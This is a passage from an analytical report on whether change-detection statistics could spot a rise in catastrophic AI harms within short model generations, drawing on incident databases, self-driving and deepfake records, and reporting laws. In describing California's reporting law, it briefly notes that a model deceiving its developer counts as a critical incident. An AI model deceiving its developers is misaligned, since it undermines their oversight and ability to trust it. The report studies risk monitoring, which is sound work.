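The strongest part of this case is that total use is growing so fast that most of it is always recent, even if individual organisations are cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. If revenue grew 4.7-fold every year, the latest twelve months would account for 79% of all the revenue the industry had ever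 earned. Revenue is only a proxy for exposure, but it would have to be a very poor one for older use to outweigh recent use.

New use could still be on old models. To find out, analysts would need each model's monthly share of use until its developer shuts it down. Release dates give only a minimum for how long models stay in service, because they remain in service after their successors come out, perhaps long after. According to Epoch's dates, Anthropic released six successors to Claude Opus 4 between August 2025 and July 2026, with a median gap of about ten weeks, and OpenAI released its main GPT-5 models 28 to 98 days apart.

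However, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. When one of them changes the model behind a popular service, thousands of organisations start using the new model without deciding to. Factory owners, by contrast, had to rebuild their factories to adopt electricity. The slow view is therefore more convincing for tasks where someone must grant an AI system new powers, as in hospitals or power grids, than for coding tools and chatbots that update automatically.

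The regime can also change while all the old models stay in use, because adding a more dangerous generation changes the tail of the harm distribution. Suppose large-harm events have a tail exponent of 1.5 when old systems cause them and 1.0 when new systems do, and the new systems cause a fifth of all such events. The chance that such an event kills more than 100,000 people is then about seven times what it was before.

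This kind of mixture is very hard to detect. Four in five events still follow the old tail, so the information per event falls from 0.095 to about 0.005. With γ = 100, Lorden's formula then gives about 890 events to detection instead of 49. Even when the new systems cause half of the events, it gives about 170. Slow adoption may well make regimes longer, but it also makes each event less informative while it lasts, and the chance of an enormous event rises long before anyone can detect the rise from the record.

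### Cars, aircraft and reactors

People had much longer to learn the risks of older technologies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, developing a product, deploying it and learning from its performance in service takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars, 45 years for aircraft and 50 years for nuclear power plants.

These figures appear in one sentence with no citation or calculation, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude. The long ones seem to cover the full life of a design, from first drawings to retirement. Engineers learn from a plane crash within months or years, without waiting 45 years to apply the lesson. The figure for cars is easier to check against another result in the same analysis, which found that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999. That improvement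 took around 15 years, which is at least compatible with a ten-year cycle. The eight-month figure for AI is longer than METR's time horizon takes to double and shorter than it takes to grow tenfold.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats the short cycle as a reason for hope, since insurers and developers might reduce losses much sooner than they did with cars or reactors. That is plausible for common failures. If a customer-service agent invents refund policies, it will do so many times in eight months, and the developer can measure whether the next version does it less often.

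Large-harm events are too rare for us to detect a change in catastrophe risk within an eight-month cycle. Lorden's formula requires about 50 events to detect a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.0. At five events a year, a ten-year cycle contains that many, but an eight-month cycle contains only about three.

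## How quickly do usable records of serious AI harm build up?

The examples so far have assumed five large-harm events a year, but the real rate is much lower. Public databases list thousands of incidents involving AI, but few are severe, and no event clearly traced to a modern AI model has killed 100 people. Records of smaller incidents depend so heavily on news coverage that a change in their number may be weak evidence of a change in danger.

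### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news articles and other reports from volunteers, and its editors group them into incidents. An entry requires only an allegation that an AI system played a part in a harm or near-harm, so a court filing with invented citations and a fatal car crash each count as one incident. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). It gained 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), a pace of about 600 a year. Of these, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records.

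The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. The monitor's monthly counts have been rising. However, it processes articles in four-day windows, so an event that stays in the news can become several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

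The total depends on the method. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, searched hundreds of millions of Chinese and English news articles and counted 54,386 incidents from 2016 to 2025, nearly forty times as many as the AIID held in mid-2026. In a test on 351 known incidents, their software produced 476. They also fitted a power law, but to the number of news reports about each incident rather than the harm it did.

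None of these totals separates serious harms from trivial ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* tries to do so for 1,600 of the AIID's incidents. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5.

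These ratings are rough. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The update also warns that language models sometimes use only a narrow part of the scale, which could hide the extreme cases that matter most for the tail. A 5 is worse than a 4, but the ratings don't measure how many times worse, and estimating a tail exponent requires sizes in deaths or money.

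### Has AI already caused a catastrophe?

An early version of New York's law on advanced AI set its threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). By that standard, no recorded event that modern AI clearly caused has been a catastrophe.

Some AIID entries do involve deaths on that scale, but whether AI caused the deaths depends on what counts as AI and what counts as a cause. One entry concerns the Boeing 737 Max that crashed into the sea in 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led an automated system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. That system followed fixed rules and was not trained on data. Another concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey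 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, and nobody knows how many of them a warning would have saved.

A third entry is about a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. Atherton lists it as a deadly strike in which a "purportedly AI-enabled targeting system" was "reportedly implicated". This wording doesn't establish whether the system used AI or what part it played in the strike.

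The size of an event can also depend on how analysts group harms. If one chatbot contributes to many separate suicides, a database could record one large event in the tail of the distribution or many small ones outside it. Sidhu and colleagues list how to group such harms as an open problem.

Even a record with no events limits how high the event rate is likely to be. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If large-harm events had occurred at a constant rate of 0.75 a year since then, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, it would take 65 years to collect the 49 events needed to detect a fall in the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.0. Counting either the earthquake or the school strike as a large-harm event caused by AI would raise the limit to about 1.2 a year and shorten the wait to about 40 years. But AI use is growing quickly, so the event rate over the last four years may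 not predict the rate over the next four well.

### A test on self-driving cars

Smaller harms are far more common, so an analyst might hope to use them to track changes in AI risk. Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, one of the few uses of AI with an official record for comparison. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage once a year.

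The news-based record is much thinner. The AIID lists 75 incidents involving self-driving cars or related systems over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. There were none in 57% of months and never more than four in one month. The average lag between an event and a report was 170 days.

Over the 85 months that both records cover, the correlation between AIID incidents and official collisions was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Abraham and colleagues then shifted one series against the other by up to six months to allow for late reports. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

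They also used each record to sort the months into six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

The comparison of breaks is the most relevant to detecting a new regime. A standard algorithm found five breaks in the official series, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. With the same settings, it found only two of these in the AIID series, February 2021 and November 2024, plus one in October 2022 that does not appear in the official series.

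News coverage of harm can rise while the harm itself falls. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Officially recorded collisions involving Cruise fell to almost zero because its cars were off the road, but the AIID series rose because the story attracted so much coverage.

This test is too harsh on the databases in one respect. The official record includes minor bumps that newspapers wouldn't cover, but they would cover a crash that killed 100 people. The low correlation was also nearly unavoidable. The monthly AIID counts had a variance of 0.75, and chance alone would have made it equal to their mean of 0.62. Even a perfect measure of the underlying rate would therefore have correlated with those counts at only about 0.4. The missed breaks are harder to excuse, although the breaks probably reflect changes in how much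 the cars drove more than changes in how dangerous each mile was.

Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by miles driven, to separate how dangerous the cars were from how much they drove. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over that period, but the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.27). If it was real, more driving was hiding an improvement in safety, because the number of incidents stayed flat. Some of the incidents also happened outside California, so the mileage doesn't cover all of them.

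The severity data are even thinner. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial. None was rated severe, not even the fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, apparently because the ratings measure effects on society and national security rather than injuries. When Abraham and colleagues gave more weight to the more severe incidents, they found a slight upward trend (p = 0.08), although the plain count was flat. A tail that was getting heavier could produce that pattern. However, only one of the three substantial incidents, the Cruise accident, involved a driverless car hurting someone. The other two were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

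Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts can identify the phase by reading the underlying incident reports, but not from counts alone. Using the AIID, they identify the main changes in California as Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Their conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it because they already knew the history. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents rises and falls with the miles driven. We cannot make that assumption when the question is whether a new generation of AI is more dangerous.

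### A break found in hindsight

Deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, provide more data. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Reports arrive much faster than for cars, with a median lag of one day since 2021. But no official record exists, so they used substitutes to correct for use and media attention. They estimated use from the number of people who had "starred" eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every two years. They estimated attention from the volume of Google searches for "deepfake".

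The number of recorded incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the corrections, the rise came about a year earlier, in March 2022, and the corrected level stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held under different model settings.

A careful correction may therefore reveal a change before the raw count does. But Abraham and colleagues found the break using data through September 2025. In the spring of 2022, an analyst would have had only a few incidents and no way to know that the level would stay high. The cause is also unclear. Abraham and colleagues link the break to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

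### Harm, use and reporting

These corrections are necessary because a count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If recorded incidents double, AI may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be covering twice as many of its failures. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing how fast each has grown.

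Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a harm when the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Matching incidents in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000. The estimate grew so much mainly because two of the 2025 entries each covered many conversations. One drew on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

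For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's own data. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it published figures on how well its models respond. Combining these with estimates of the number of American users, Mengesha and colleagues calculate that the number of these conversations tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful responses rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations that received a harmful response fell from 60% to about a third.

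This estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Allowing for rough errors in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

The yearly figures also average over a change of model. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October. The 2025 average of about a third doesn't describe any of these periods. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period. If a developer released a dangerous model and replaced it four months later, comparing yearly totals could miss it completely.

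Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Malicious use is also the largest category in the MIT data, with 567 of the 1,498 incidents.

### Incidents compared with use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the same comparison for advanced AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents about doubled each year, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year. The number of incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

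The size of the fall depends heavily on which measures are compared:

| Measure of incidents | Measure of use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 87.5% |

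Only the OpenAI comparison uses two figures from the same provider, and it shows a much smaller improvement. But it covers just one year, and moderation actions can rise simply because a company looks harder for violations.

The analysis lists its limitations. Its index has only three yearly data points, and some 2023 figures are missing. The index counts lawsuits and misuse that companies prevented alongside actual harms. Most measures of use cover consumers, although the analysis is mainly about businesses, which have reason not to disclose their failures. Its firmest conclusion is that use is growing much faster than recorded incidents. The ratio between the two does not measure how losses are distributed.

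*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives examples of the largest losses but no index of them. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false claims from Google's AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Several families have since filed wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

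The largest loss would tend to rise even if the tail had not changed, because more incidents give more chances for an extreme one. If incidents double every year for three years and α stays at 1.5, the largest loss in a year typically quadruples over that period. The increase from a refund of a few hundred dollars to a loss of tens of millions is far larger, but these are selected examples. The Boeing crash was deadlier than any of them and happened four years before the first of them.

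### Late reports and replaced models

A harm may be recorded after the model involved has gone out of use. Atherton lists 148 entries from a batch that began in May 2026, and at least 17 of them concern events from before May 2025. One is a suicide attempt in March 2025, after GPT-4o had allegedly reinforced a man's delusions. The entry appeared at least nine months after GPT-5 was released.

Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting lags for self-driving cars. It implies that half of reports arrive within about 17 days, but one in eight takes more than a year. If reports about an AI generation followed the same curve, nearly a fifth would arrive after the generation ended if it lasted 18 months, and more than a quarter if it lasted eight. The real lags may be longer, since Abraham and colleagues left out lags of more than five years.

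Late entries can also create false patterns. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched older local coverage and added a group of earlier incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms happen, but an algorithm that detects breaks could easily flag a cluster as a real change.

For a catastrophe, the lag would probably come from attribution. People would hear of the disaster within hours, but establishing AI's part in it might take years. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the result might look like any other outbreak until investigators found the person responsible. Mengesha and colleagues describe attribution as one of several filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the report then has to get into the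 database.

Even when investigators know AI was involved, they may not know which generation to blame. Some of the people in the chatbot suicide cases had exchanged thousands of messages, and a developer can change the model during such an exchange. A criminal might plan an attack with one model and carry it out with its successor. Sidhu and colleagues note that the evidence is often scattered across developers, cloud providers and application makers, and that AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace what happened.

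Assigning events to the wrong generation makes the difference between generations harder to detect. If half of the events that analysts assign to a new generation belong to the old one, detecting the fall from 1.5 to 1.0 takes about 170 events instead of 49. It takes the same number when old and new systems each cause half of the events.

### Reporting laws

Legal reporting duties could shorten the lag and make attribution easier. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term includes deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so makes a catastrophe more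 likely, even if nobody is hurt. New York's law uses the same definition and takes effect in January 2027.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act also sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so providers are unlikely to file many reports on these systems before then. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

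A developer usually knows which version of its model was running, so its reports could resolve much of the confusion between generations. A 15-day deadline is also far shorter than the average lag of 170 days for self-driving cars. However, neither California nor New York requires public disclosure, and the EU has no duty to combine or publish its reports, so independent analysts may never see them. These laws also cover only incidents and not how much a model is used, whereas California's rules for self-driving cars cover both collisions and miles driven.

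A new law that brings missing events into the record can make the risk appear to change. Suppose the true tail exponent is 1.0, so that 10% of events with more than 100 deaths also exceed 1,000. Before the law, investigators trace every event above 1,000 deaths to AI, but only half of the smaller ones. Events above 1,000 deaths then make up 18% of the record, which suggests an exponent of about 0.74. Once the law adds the missing events, the share falls to 10% and the tail appears much lighter, although AI is as dangerous as before.

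## Can the change be detected before the regime ends, or by looking back afterwards?

If the harms are disasters that kill more than 100 people, the change usually can't be detected either before the regime ends or afterwards. Suppose a new generation of AI lowers the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.0, lasts one year and causes five such disasters. A reliable alarm has only a few percent chance of sounding before the generation ends. An analyst who looks back, knowing the old exponent and exactly when the generation began and ended, has about a 27% chance of finding the change. Fraud and ordinary cyber losses are thousands of times more frequent, so the same tests could detect such a change in them within months or even days.

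### What event rate does detection require?

A regime that lasts L years produces λ × L large-harm events on average, where λ is the event rate. Each event adds D, the information per event, to the evidence for a change. By Lorden's formula, the total has to reach ln(γ), where γ is the average number of events between false alarms:

λ × L × D > ln(γ)

With γ = 100, the right side is 4.61. That corresponds to about 49 events for a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.0 and about 15 for a fall to 0.75. Dividing by the lifetime gives the event rate that detection requires:

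| Regime lifetime | Events a year, α from 1.5 to 1.0 | Events a year, α from 1.5 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 365 | 112 |
| 131 days | 137 | 42 |
| One year | 49 | 15 |
| 18 months | 33 | 10 |
| Three years | 16 | 5 |
| Ten years | 5 | 1.5 |

A model leads Epoch AI's index for a median of seven weeks. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every 131 days. The working figure for the length of a regime was 18 months, and the slow-adoption case runs up to ten years.

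A large enough change can be detected from far fewer events. If the exponent fell from 1.5 to 0.5, D would be 0.90 and about five events would be enough. One event in ten would then kill more than 10,000 people, compared with one in a thousand before. Moderate changes are the most likely to go undetected, like the fall to 1.0, which still makes the average event about six times as deadly.

The condition concerns averages, so meeting it does not guarantee an alarm. Because the sizes follow a power law, we can calculate the chance that the evidence gathered since the change reaches 4.61 within a given number of events. For the fall to 1.0, that chance is 22% within 25 events, 57% within 49, and 89% within 98. A CUSUM test does at least this well, and somewhat better if its running total is already above zero when the change happens. To be fairly confident of detecting the change in time, we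 would therefore need to double every figure in the table.

With only five events, a CUSUM test that starts from zero has a 0.4% chance of reaching 4.61. Lowering the limit to 1.81, which allows a false alarm every 100 events, raises the chance to about 17%.

### Which harms are frequent enough?

Fraud easily meets the condition. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI's internet crime centre logged 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, an average of about $40,000 per complaint. At that rate, 49 complaints arrive in about 19 hours. Even if only the largest 1% of complaints counted, 49 would arrive in 80 days, less than the 131 days in the table.

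These complaints make up only about 2% of the roughly one million that the centre received. SecureWorld describes the AI figure as a minimum, and it presumably depends on whether victims notice that a voice or message was fake. The 2025 report was also the centre's first to include a section on AI, so an analyst may have no comparable data from earlier years for estimating the old exponent. Total complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

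Cyber losses are a closer case. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of more than 150,000 security incidents, found that organisations reported or discovered about 3,000 significant incidents per quarter in 2024, up from about 450 in 2008. At 12,000 a year, an analyst could test the tail of the loss distribution every few days, but the typical loss was only about $3 million.

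Very large cyber losses are much rarer. An earlier edition, the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), examined the 103 largest losses from 2015 to 2019, or about 21 a year. Half exceeded $47 million, and five, or one a year, exceeded $1 billion. At these rates, collecting 49 events takes more than two years for the whole group and 49 years for losses above $1 billion.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the exponent. If 52 losses exceed $47 million and five exceed $1 billion, α is about 0.76, similar to the exponents for war. Halving the minimum loss for inclusion should then raise the rate from 21 to about 35 losses a year, just enough for an 18-month regime. However, the events are not fully independent, because a single campaign, the NotPetya malware, accounts for nearly a fifth of the losses in the set.

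The larger problem is that most of these losses have little to do with AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that AI does not yet appear as a cause of cyber insurance claims on its own, although it amplifies existing threats. If AI changes the tail of only some cyber losses, the rest make that change harder to detect, just as old AI systems make a change in new ones harder to detect.

Cyber losses also show why one test of the tail is not enough. Between 2008 and 2024, according to the Cyentia Institute, the median loss rose 15-fold, to almost $3 million, while extreme losses rose only fivefold, to $32 million. An extreme loss was about 34 times the median at the start and 11 times at the end. A test of the exponent might well show a lighter tail even though cyberattacks became much more expensive over the same period. Changes in which losses companies disclose could also explain part of the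 shift.

AI-caused mass-casualty events are too rare for a change in their tail exponent to be detected within an 18-month regime. Detection would require 33 events a year, but the absence of any clear case since ChatGPT's release suggests a rate below about 0.75. If AI did cause 33 such disasters a year, people would act without waiting for a test of the tail exponent. On average, the test would detect the change after 49 events, which would have killed at least 4,900 people. With an exponent of 1.0, the expected toll would be about 88,000.

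### Can growing use close the gap?

More use means more events, so λ should rise over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year. If large-harm events grew at the same rate, starting from 0.75 a year, and each regime lasted 18 months, the first five regimes would produce about 2, 6, 16, 45 and 127 events. The fifth, which would begin six years from now, would be the first to reach 49.

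Slower growth pushes that date back. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), a survey for the security industry, found a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks. If large-harm events grew by that much each year, the seventh regime, beginning in nine years, would be the first with enough of them to detect the change.

The starting rate is also an upper limit. If the true rate is a tenth of that, annual doubling takes another 3.3 years to make up the difference.

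Shorter regimes delay detection less than one might expect, provided they stop getting shorter. With steady nine-month regimes and annual doubling, detection becomes feasible for a regime that begins in just under seven years. But if each regime lasts half as long as the one before, starting at 18 months, the first four produce about 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.9 events. The number of events per regime then keeps falling, because λ has less and less time to grow between regimes. During a seven-week regime, annual doubling raises λ by only about 10%, so making the next regime 10% shorter is enough to cancel the effect of that increase.

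Growth in use can therefore outpace shorter lifetimes, but only after several years in which AI disasters become dozens of times more common. Safeguards that reduce harm per use would delay that point.

### When a late alarm counts as a miss

An alarm that sounds after a regime has ended may still be useful. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, distinguish cases by the purpose of the alarm. A water company still wants to know about contamination that has already passed, so a late alarm is worse than an early one but still useful. If a missile or a computer attack has already hit its target, detecting it no longer helps. A radar operator may have only seconds to start tracking an aircraft, even if the aircraft stays in range for an hour.

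A court assigning liability for an AI disaster can use a finding that arrives after the model has retired, as can an engineer designing the next model. But a regulator deciding whether to restrict the current model needs the finding while that model is still in use. The deadline may come well before the model retires, for instance if its developer is about to publish the parameters.

A test can average a long time between false alarms and still produce many of them in some periods, so Sokolov and colleagues prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm in every stretch of a given length. They prove that a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in any stretch of 49 events must average at least 932 events between false alarms. A CUSUM test with its limit at 4.61 has roughly a 2% chance of a false alarm in each such stretch, so it meets this stricter standard.

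#### A test that forgets

CUSUM keeps the average delay short, which is a different goal from raising an alarm before a deadline. Tajer and Heydari derive the test that, for a given γ, maximises the chance of an alarm within the first ξ observations after a change. They average this chance over the possible dates of the change.

The test uses the likelihood ratio of each observation, ℓ, which is the exponential of the score in a CUSUM test. After observation t it computes

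W = ℓ(t) + ℓ(t)ℓ(t−1) + … + ℓ(t)ℓ(t−1)⋯ℓ(t−ξ+1)

Each term measures the evidence that the change began at a particular observation. The first term is for a change that began at the latest observation, the second for one that began an observation earlier, and so on. CUSUM compares every possible start and uses only the one with the most evidence. The new test adds the terms, because an alarm counts as a success whichever start within the window is the true one. It leaves out evidence from before the window because a change that began that long ago already counts as a miss.

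With a window of one observation, W is the latest likelihood ratio and the test becomes the Shewhart chart, which evaluates each event separately. Heydari and Tajer (2018), in *Quickest Search for a Change Point*, had already proved that the Shewhart chart is the best possible test when the alarm must sound on the first changed observation.

Tajer and Heydari compared the methods on random numbers whose average rises by one standard deviation, with a window of two observations. With about one false alarm per 100 observations, their test succeeded 19% of the time, the Shewhart chart 18% and CUSUM 10%. With about one per 20, all three succeeded 43% to 46% of the time. In this example, their test has little advantage over the Shewhart chart, but CUSUM does much worse than both when false alarms must be rare.

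The same happens with large-harm events. In the earlier example of a regime with five events and a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.0, the Shewhart chart detects the change 21% of the time and CUSUM 17%, at one false alarm per 100 events. At one false alarm per 2,300 events, the Shewhart chart detects it 3% of the time and CUSUM 0.4%. CUSUM has an advantage when the record is long, but five events are too few for it to appear.

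A short window makes it especially hard to confirm that a new generation is safer. In one of Tajer and Heydari's examples, no single observation can raise the likelihood ratio more than fivefold, so CUSUM starting from zero cannot reach a strict alarm threshold within two observations, whatever their values. The evidence each event can give for a lighter tail is also capped, so CUSUM needs at least 12 events to detect a rise in the tail exponent from 1.0 to 1.5. If a safer regime produces fewer than 12 events, CUSUM cannot confirm the improvement from their sizes.

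An enormous improvement can still be detected within a short window. Tajer and Heydari also simulated exponential data whose rate parameter rises from 1 to 8, with a window of three observations. If the data are the logarithms of event sizes, this is the same as the tail exponent rising from 1 to 8. With about one false alarm per 50 observations, the full test succeeded 89% of the time in the worst case, compared with 83% for a simpler version with a fixed limit.

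The full test adjusts its limit to the recent evidence, and the computation needed to find those limits grows very quickly with the length of the window. The full test is practical only for windows of two or perhaps three observations. A window of 49 events would require approximations or the version with a fixed limit.

The fixed limit is good enough when the window is long. Tajer and Heydari prove that its chance of success approaches 100% as γ grows, if the window stays longer than ln(γ)/D by a fixed proportion. Lorden's formula contains the same quantity, so timely detection also becomes feasible at roughly 49 events. They do not prove that detection must fail in shorter windows. In their simulations, as false alarms become rarer, the chance that the evidence reaches the limit falls if the window is shorter than ln(γ)/D and rises if it is longer, but it rises slowly when the window is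 only a little longer.

#### Regimes of unpredictable length

A regulator rarely knows how many events a regime will produce. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, study changes that have a constant chance, ρ, of ending after each observation. They prove that a modified CUSUM test is optimal. It multiplies the evidence so far by 1 − ρ at every step, because older evidence is less relevant when the change is more likely to have ended since.

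This discount is large for short regimes. If a regime produces five events on average, ρ is 0.2 and the test subtracts 0.22 from every score. A drop in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.0 adds 0.095 per event, so the running total tends to fall even after the tail has changed. Only an unusually large event, or several in quick succession, can trigger the alarm. The total tends to rise only if regimes average more than about 11 events.

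Tartakovsky and colleagues simulated changes that shift the average of the data by 1.2 standard deviations, and limited the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% in any 20 observations. D is 0.72 in that example, more than seven times its value for the fall to 1.0. Even so, the optimal test detected only 15% of changes when they lasted five observations on average, 35% when they lasted ten and 56% when they lasted 20.

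A moving sum, which adds up the evidence from a fixed number of recent observations, detected 14%, 31% and 47% of the same changes. For power-law data, this method uses only the logarithms of the last few events' sizes, so the analyst does not have to guess the new exponent. This may justify the small loss in performance, since nobody knows how dangerous the next generation of AI will be.

### Adding up several short regimes

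In the models of Tajer and Heydari and of Tartakovsky and colleagues, the old process returns once a temporary change ends. But an AI generation is usually followed by a newer one, which may be more dangerous still. Several regimes in a row could each be too short to detect but together provide enough evidence that the tail has changed.

Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, analyse this situation. Their motivating example is a power grid that goes through several temporary phases after a line fails, before settling into a lasting new state. They show that evidence adds up across the phases, and that the best possible test sounds the alarm at about the point where

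d₁I₁ + d₂I₂ + … > ln(γ)

Here d₁ is the number of observations in the first phase, and I₁ is the information each observation provides against the original distribution. Later phases use the same notation.

Suppose the exponent starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.25, 1.0 and 0.75 in three successive generations, each with 12 large-harm events. Detecting each change separately would take about 260, 49 and 15 events, so no generation has enough on its own. If the evidence is added across generations, the first two contribute 0.21 and 1.13 towards the 4.61 needed for detection. The third adds 0.31 per event, so the total reaches 4.61 after about 11 of its 12 events.

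The test keeps a separate running score for each phase, and each score can build on the evidence from earlier phases. The analyst doesn't need to know how long any phase lasts, but has to specify the phases and their order in advance. For AI, that means guessing the exponents of generations that don't exist yet. The guesses can include both increases and decreases. In one simulation by Zou and colleagues, the average rose, then fell below its original level by the same amount. But a steady decline in the exponent is easier to specify than a mixture of better and worse generations.

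The sum is also optimistic for regimes this short. Zou and colleagues prove their result for very large phases and very large γ. One version of their test has a simple guarantee against false alarms but subtracts a penalty each time it moves to a new phase. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, half of the 4.61 that an alarm requires. The other version has no penalty, but its guarantee requires a higher limit.

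Such an alarm indicates only that harms no longer follow the original tail, which might date from three generations ago. It does not identify which generation changed the tail, so a regulator could not use it alone to choose which model to restrict.

### Looking back at a finished regime

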